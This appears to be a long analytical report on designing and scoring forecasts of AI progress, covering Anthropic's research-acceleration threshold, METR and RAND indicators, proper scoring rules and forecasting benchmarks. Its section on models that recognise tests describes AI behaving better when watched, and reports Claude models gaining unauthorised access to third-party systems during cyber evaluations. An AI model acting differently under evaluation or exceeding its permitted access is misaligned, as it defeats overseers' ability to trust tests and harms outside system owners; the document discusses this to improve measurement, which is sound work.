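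Incentives make a high risk rating more believable than a low one. Astra's rating of critical delayed OpenAI and restricted what it could sell, while a lower rating would have done neither. But a frightening rating can also advertise a powerful model. A government tester with full access could settle the matter by attempting a fixed set of break-ins and publishing only how many succeeded, which would give attackers little help.

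### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

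This apparently measurable threshold had produced several different answers within three months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds an outside view.

| When | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in public | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
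| August 2026 | Anthropic, in the private version | Probably just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| November 2026 | METR | The models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, in its filing for a share sale | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 2026 | Cotra, speaking for herself | Apparently crossed already |

METR had unusually good evidence about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable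 analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

The threshold of 2 lies inside the interval, so the data can't show which side of it Anthropic is on. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models that the public had never used.

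The second condition also causes problems. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic is close to the threshold if all of the acceleration counts, but further from it if only AI's share counts.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially to anyone worried about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions mean that a forecaster has to trust METR's judgement or do without an answer.

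Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous report. Because the company announced these changes, they are revisions and not goalpost shifting.

The threshold would work better as an indicator if Anthropic named one index, specified the baseline period, said whether internal models count, and let METR publish a yes or no each quarter on whether the threshold had been met. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so such a short answer seems compatible with the company's secrecy.

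### Reviews of the risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic goes beyond capability thresholds and rates the chance of catastrophe in words. Its August report raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Forecasters can't score these ratings because the words have no fixed probabilities. If "low" covers everything from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the risk could grow fiftyfold without changing the rating.

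METR published its review of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The rating was therefore probably right, but it would not have been a reliable warning if the risk had been higher. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, capability indicators deserve more attention than the rating.

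Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a forecasting question that named such a review as its source would need a rule for what happens if the company blocks publication.

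A company's evidence can be weak even when its conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's case.

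Surveys matter more as tests stop measuring further progress. A commentary on the later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. A designer then has to choose among judgement, surveys and measures of speed, none of which an outsider can easily repeat.

Asking several companies the same question can reduce the dependence on a single one. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they run without their developer's knowledge or permission. If METR repeated the assessment on a fixed schedule with the same criteria, forecasters would have a series of results to predict.

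### RAND's two triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose two events that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. One is AI completing multiweek software projects by itself. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

The first trigger is close, but its date depends on the success rate used. METR's 50% time horizon was about 40 working hours in November 2026. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two working weeks in about March 2027. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% time horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one. If that ratio still holds, the 80% time horizon is now about four hours and, at the same pace, would reach two weeks after 4.3 more doublings, in about March 2028.

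To resolve this trigger, someone would need a set of real projects that took skilled people at least two weeks, a record of every human intervention, and reviewers to decide whether the finished software was acceptable. Companies already have most of this in their project records. An outside tester would have to commission the projects, and at 80 hours or more each, even 30 would take one skilled person more than a year.

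The second trigger lacks a unit. A laboratory might have 60 tasks that take a person one hour each and 40 that take 20 hours each. If AI does all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 60% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours. Hours are the better unit, because a company can't raise the figure by splitting easy work into more tasks.

The best-known company figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. It appears in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It is unclear whether leading a task counts as substantially automating it. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

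A simple model connects this trigger to Anthropic's. It assumes that research consists of sequential steps, that AI does its share instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does a share f of the work, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast, so automating half of it doubles the pace. AI's estimated contribution of 1.7 would correspond to about 41% of the work, and 26% would correspond to only 1.35 times the original pace. The model is crude because it ignores the time experiments take to run on computers, but it suggests that the two thresholds describe roughly the same point, so a company that reported very different progress towards them would need to explain the difference.

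Under another definition, from *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), AI research is fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This definition avoids counting tasks, but no company will run the experiment, so even the clairvoyant would struggle to look up the answer. A company could get a partial answer by giving one research team two weeks off and comparing its AI agents' progress with the progress made in a normal two weeks. This wouldn't measure the long-term value of people who choose research directions.

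Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track automation internally in a standard format. Since no company wants to go first, they suggest voluntary agreements among companies or a government-run scheme for sharing information.

They also warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Their triggers are meant to prompt a reassessment, but officials who find the result inconvenient can reassess and do nothing. As a middle course, a government could commit in advance to a procedure, such as publishing a revised plan, or its reasons for keeping the old one, within 60 days of either event.

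### Models that recognise tests

Many of these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. But a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that models might notice tests more often than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misalignment. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the same concern, according to a summary on PulseAugur.

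Suppose a model disobeys its instructions in 10% of real situations that tempt it to, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see disobedience in only 2% of runs, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 runs. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 0.003%. As models get better at recognising tests, the measured rate could fall while the real one stayed the same or rose.

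Measures of capability are less affected by what a model believes about its situation, because a model can fail on purpose but can't succeed at something beyond its ability. A model that solves a capture-the-flag challenge without help has the skill, but a failure is harder to interpret. A forecasting question about a dangerous capability is therefore safer if a demonstration resolves it as Yes and the author describes No as "not shown" rather than "not able".

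Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believes it is in a test may behave better or worse than it would in real work, so these incidents are hard to use as evidence of what the models would do elsewhere.

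Records of ordinary use partly solve this problem because a model is less likely to identify ordinary use as a test. But the number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It found the fourth in a set that the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A count of announced incidents would have risen from three to four, although the fourth had happened in January, months before the first announcement. An indicator based on incidents therefore needs to be a rate, such as serious incidents per million transcripts searched, and to use a fixed search method.

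Testers can also directly measure how well a model recognizes tests, by mixing tests with records of real work and asking the model which are which. Publishing the model's accuracy beside each result on conduct would show readers how much to trust that result. If a model can tell the two apart 95% of the time, a perfect record in tests is very weak evidence about how it behaves in real work.

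## Collecting forecasts and scoring them

An indicator's information value can be calculated only if forecasters report what they believe. Some might exaggerate to get attention, and others might stay near 50% to avoid looking foolish. A proper scoring rule discourages both with a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their real beliefs.

### Three scoring formulas

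*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews the three most common rules.

| Rule | Formula | Suits | Good scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (p − y)² | Yes-or-no questions | Low, from 0 to 1 |
| Log score | ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't | Yes-or-no questions | High, with 0 as the maximum and no minimum |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx | Dates and quantities | Low, in the question's own units |

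In the first two rows, p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the CRPS, y is the actual date or quantity, F(x) is the forecaster's probability of a result of x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore a Brier score added up over every threshold x.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q.

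The plain distance between p and y is not proper, because someone who believes 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) add that proper rules encourage care as well as honesty, since a forecaster who does more research can expect a better score.

### Scoring 2.3% and 8.6%

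AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI specialists had given it 8.6%.

| | Forecast of 2.3% | Forecast of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happened | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score, had it not happened | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Log score, event happened | −3.77 | −2.45 |
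| Log score, had it not happened | −0.02 | −0.09 |

By the Brier score, both forecasts were very bad, and 8.6% was slightly better than 2.3%. Their scores differ by 0.12, as much as the scores of 50% and 64% forecasts for an event that happened. The log score depends on the ratio between forecasts, and 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%. Their log scores therefore differ by 1.32, as much as those of 24% and 90% forecasts.

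One event can't show which group had the better estimate. Across many similar questions with the same two forecasts, 8.6% would score better under either rule if more than about 5% of the events happened.

The log score suits questions about risk because their probabilities are often small. If a catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get nearly equal Brier scores (0.998 and 0.980) but clearly different log scores (−6.9 and −4.6). However, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes the criticism that the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, so platforms usually limit how extreme a forecast can be.

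Two proper scoring rules can also rank the same people differently. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.5% and 80%, and the other gave them 10% and 50%. The first forecaster has a slightly better Brier total (1.03 against 1.06), but the second has a much better log total (−3.0 against −5.5). *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, and publishing both takes almost no extra work.

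### Scoring date questions before they resolve

A question such as "When will AI first do a week of research unaided?" may stay open for years. A designer can convert it into a yes-or-no question for each year and score the forecasts as each deadline passes. If two people forecast at the start of 2024 and the event has not happened by the end of 2026, their forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 can all be scored.

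| Deadline (end of year) | Early forecaster | Brier score | Late forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 0.040 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 2025 | 40% | 0.160 | 10% | 0.010 |
| 2026 | 60% | 0.360 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Average so far | | 0.187 | | 0.018 |

The late forecaster has a clear but provisional lead. Suppose the early forecaster gave 75% for 2027 and 85% for 2028, and the late forecaster gave 30% and 40%. If the event happens in 2027, the early forecaster will be ahead, with a five-year average of 0.129 against the late forecaster's 0.181.

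Adding up the yearly Brier scores approximates the CRPS, so this method scores the part of the forecast that covers the years that have already passed. The yearly questions overlap, so their average should count as one result instead of three. The log score avoids the overlap. Until the event happens, each forecaster's score is the log of the probability they gave to the event taking at least this long, which is ln 0.4 = −0.92 for the early forecaster and ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the late one.

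Leaving out unresolved questions would favour people who expect everything soon. Suppose someone predicts that ten things will happen in 2025, and two of them do. A scorer who counts only resolved questions would record two perfect predictions, but one who asks whether each thing happened in 2025 would record two successes and eight failures. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays of the same name, marks the prediction of AGI by 2027 "open" and an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 "pending". That is fair to claims without probabilities, but if Aschenbrenner had given a probability for each year, the scorer could already have graded those for the early years.

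*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* points out that the CRPS favours results near the median of a forecast, even if the forecaster thought them very unlikely. This can happen when a forecaster expects one of two outcomes that are far apart. Suppose someone is sure that an event will happen either in 2026–27 or in 2039–40, with equal chances. If it happens at the start of 2027, the CRPS is 3.33 years. If it happens in the middle of 2033, which they had ruled out, the CRPS is 3.08 years, which is better because lower scores are better. The log score in that second case would be minus infinity.

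### Baselines and skill

A score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Skill compares the forecaster's average penalty with that of a simple rule that anyone could have followed:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's penalty ÷ baseline's penalty)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, a forecaster who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

For AI, the choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast looks skillful. In August 2025, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 150. For June 2026, a no-change baseline would have given 150, and a trend of 14 points a year would have given about 161.7. The actual score was 162.5. A forecaster who predicted 158 would have been off by 4.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the no-change baseline and 0.8 for the trend. Their skill would be 0.64 against the first baseline and about −4.6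 against the second. This comparison favors the trend because Epoch AI estimated the 14 points partly from later data. A designer should fix both baselines when the question opens.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities earned them largely by expecting straight lines on logarithmic charts to continue. A forecaster who beats a "no change" baseline may therefore have done no more than extend a line. Nardo also doubts that the method works for politics and culture, where those forecasters have a worse record, so skill at forecasting benchmark results is weak evidence of skill at forecasting whether a government will regulate AI.

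### Why ten questions can count as fewer than two

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that AI will pass each of ten difficult benchmarks this year. There is a 20% chance that progress is unexpectedly fast, in which case AI has an 80% chance of passing each benchmark. Otherwise, it has a 5% chance of passing each one. The overall chance for each benchmark is therefore 20%, and the forecaster correctly gives that estimate for all ten.

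If progress is ordinary, the forecaster's average Brier score will be about 0.07, which looks excellent. If progress is fast, it will be about 0.52, worse than answering 50% to everything. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but unexpectedly fast progress changes all ten results.

Because the ten questions share a cause, the chance that at least eight benchmarks are beaten is about one in seven. If the questions were independent, it would be about one in 13,000, so a reader who assumed independence would think the forecaster had made a huge mistake.

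By a standard formula, n questions with correlation r between any two are as informative about average accuracy as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. In this example, r is about 0.56, so the ten questions are as informative as about 1.6 independent ones. Correlation between questions also affects totals of log scores. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that such a total equals the log of the probability the forecaster gave to all the outcomes together only if the events are independent.

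Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026, recorded in *Hurtling through 2026*, are spread more widely. They cover game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. Each area has an easier task, given about an 80% chance, and a harder one, given about 20%. The forecasts are still linked, since a system that can do the harder task in a pair can usually do the easier one, and faster general progress would help with all ten tasks.

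A scorer can group questions that depend on the same trend, average the scores within each group and count each group once. Questions from several separate years help more than another 50 benchmarks from the same year in testing whether forecasters systematically underestimate AI.

### Medians and framing

Platforms have to combine many answers into one. Metaculus takes the median for yes-or-no questions, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating. For numerical questions, it averages the forecasters' whole distributions.

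Medians can distort forecasts on questions with several options. Suppose three people give the options "slow", "medium" and "fast" probabilities of 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. Metaculus rescales such medians to total 100%, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. A plain average would have given "fast" 30%. Because the median hides the third person's confidence in "fast", a designer should publish the spread of forecasts as well.

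The framing of a question can matter as much as the method of combining forecasts. In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the probability of reaching it by a given year. Asking for probabilities tends to produce later dates. The order of questions may also matter, since someone who has just estimated the chance of human extinction may think differently about next year's benchmarks. A designer can randomly split the group in half, give each half a different question order and framing, and publish any difference in their forecasts.

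AI forecasters need the same check. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most political questions, but it could lower forecasts of AI progress. Running the bots on the same questions with and without that sentence would show the size of any effect.

### Incentives and thin markets

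Prizes can weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose 100 people compete on the ten linked benchmark questions, and only the winner gets paid. Ninety-nine of them honestly forecast 20% on every question. If the last person forecasts 80% on every question, they will score very badly if progress is ordinary but win outright if it is fast. This gives them a 20% chance of winning, compared with roughly 1% if they had forecast honestly. Paying everyone in proportion to their score reduces the incentive to exaggerate.

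Prediction markets reward accuracy with money, but many have little money in them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that skilled traders can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. In markets with even less money, nobody may bother to correct a wrong price, and one determined buyer can move the price.

Distant deadlines make mispricing in prediction markets worse. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within ten years, but the market prices it at 8%. A trader can buy a No contract for 92 cents and expect about 97 cents back, a gain of roughly 0.5% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the price can stay wrong.

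### Questions that resolve too late

Forecasters can't expect a reward for being right about 2100. One remedy is to score them on questions about the same subject that resolve sooner, as with the yearly deadlines above. Another is reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters and is rewarded for the accuracy of that prediction.

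Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) propose a related method in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters answer one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each answer. Most forecasters are then paid according to how close their forecasts were to the last one, on the theory that the last forecaster had seen the most information.

Both methods reward effort, but neither compares forecasts with actual outcomes. If a whole profession underestimates AI, its members will predict one another accurately and earn full payment. People with an unusual view would also earn more by hiding it. A designer should therefore ask forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions about the group.

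### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests AI on questions about future events. Nobody knows the answers when the models forecast, so the answers can't be in the training data. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

In October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extrapolated the trend and expected AI to catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from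 the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its criticism of the comparison is sound. The institute itself says the statistical adjustment linking the two periods gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

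Good Judgment also asks whether the models are forecasting at all or mostly copying the market prices given in their instructions. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point scale for market questions. About three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

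Copying therefore explains many respectable scores, but probably not the two best. The analysis also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a more recent price, from the day the forecasts were due. None demonstrably beat that price after correction for the number of tests. The humans had also seen the displayed price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right".

Dominus found another problem for anyone who writes questions about this leaderboard, which is that old scores can change. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the benchmark rescales scores as more questions resolve. New data can also change old scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

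### The FutureEval results

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
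|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are differences in log score multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a lead of 20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more, or 50.1% instead of 50%.

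Either team could still have a modest real advantage, because the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking the top four places. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, calls these "exhibition results" rather than strict comparisons. Given these results and the two benchmarks, it is reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to skilled people on short-range questions with clear criteria.

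### What cheap forecasts change

Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A designer could get AI forecasts on 1,000 questions for $8,000, which is enough questions to cover every part of a bundled question, with a probability for each year.

A designer can also test a question's wording before publishing it by asking an AI to forecast two versions meant to be equivalent. If the AI gives 20% to one and 45% to the other, the designer has found an ambiguity while it is still easy to fix.

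The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI forecasts to track risk. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, that median was a 6% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the institute's human experts had given 2% on a similar question. Nobody can yet say whether the models or the experts are more accurate. Four models trained on much the same text may share their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

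The dashboard also includes nearer-term forecasts, which will help test it. Its median forecast for the leading Epoch Capabilities Index score in March 2027 was 176. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from June 2026 gives 173.

### What cheap forecasts leave unsolved

An AI forecaster can't make up for bad criteria in a question. Astral Codex Ten asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, and two AI systems answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, but the range depended on how one read an ambiguous phrase, so more research would not have narrowed it.

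Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Real events can't be replayed, so success in the game would be encouraging but incomplete evidence that models can answer conditional questions about the real world.

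There is also little evidence of how well people or AI systems forecast long-range questions, because their track records come mostly from questions that resolve within months. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) called even excellent human forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Testing an AI on old questions doesn't solve this, since it may have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research showing that models do not forecast past events properly when told to pretend they don't know the outcome.

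Forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress even over short periods. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0.

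## What past forecasts show about forecasters and indicators

Forecasters had underestimated AI for years before they gave a Millennium Prize solution in 2026 a 5% chance. But several of the most famous predictions by technology leaders failed because they were too optimistic. Whether forecasters seem to underestimate or overestimate AI therefore depends on whose forecasts are scored.

### Early records

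Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI will arrive. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions and found that over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

Forecasts of benchmark scores could be checked sooner. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of several test scores for June 2022. The forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was a little slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers could still correctly label pictures that had been deliberately altered.

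Getting clear answers to forecasting questions has already been a problem. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to over six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

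The tournament's 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, made their forecasts between June and October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later did.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
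|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But better language models raised every score in the table, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Some warning was available, because the MATH result that exceeded the predictions of Steinhardt's forecasters came out while the tournament was starting.

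Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions suggest why the experts' advantage on AI did not hold across all subjects. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

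Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Both are easy to predict with a simple rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

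The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while domain experts put it at 3%. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on any of the long-run risks. Only a few questions about AI had resolved, so the test was unlikely to settle whose views to trust. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

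### The LEAP panel

A one-time tournament can't show whether people learn from their mistakes, so in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly and is due to run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Participants give probabilities and write down their reasons.

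In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), expert groups made similar forecasts, but individual experts differed a lot. The paper attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

Most of the panel's questions are still open. The table combines the institute's reports with the forecasts that Todd, a panel member, scored in October 2026.

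| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected saturation by the end of 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts' median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Medians of 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
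| Share of work tasks using AI at the end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts in every row missed in the same direction, though some of the misses are less impressive than they look. The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented there that the problem set had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. Before that, the four leading models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 15% to 58%. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of 15. The experts were too low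 on either figure, but 15 problems are too few to measure their error to the nearest ten points.

The time-horizon forecasts were partly out of date when people made them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on 20 April with a baseline of 1.5 hours. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but METR did not publish the model's 3-hour result until 8 May. Forecasters who expected the figure to double by December were therefore predicting something an existing model could already do. Todd dates the same achievement to April, presumably because the model came out then.

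Todd's own forecast was 6 hours by the end of 2026. He considers it on track, but that is hard to check. Applying Claude Opus 4.6's ratio between the two time horizons to METR's November figure gives about 4 hours, while extending the Mythos result at one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 12 hours.

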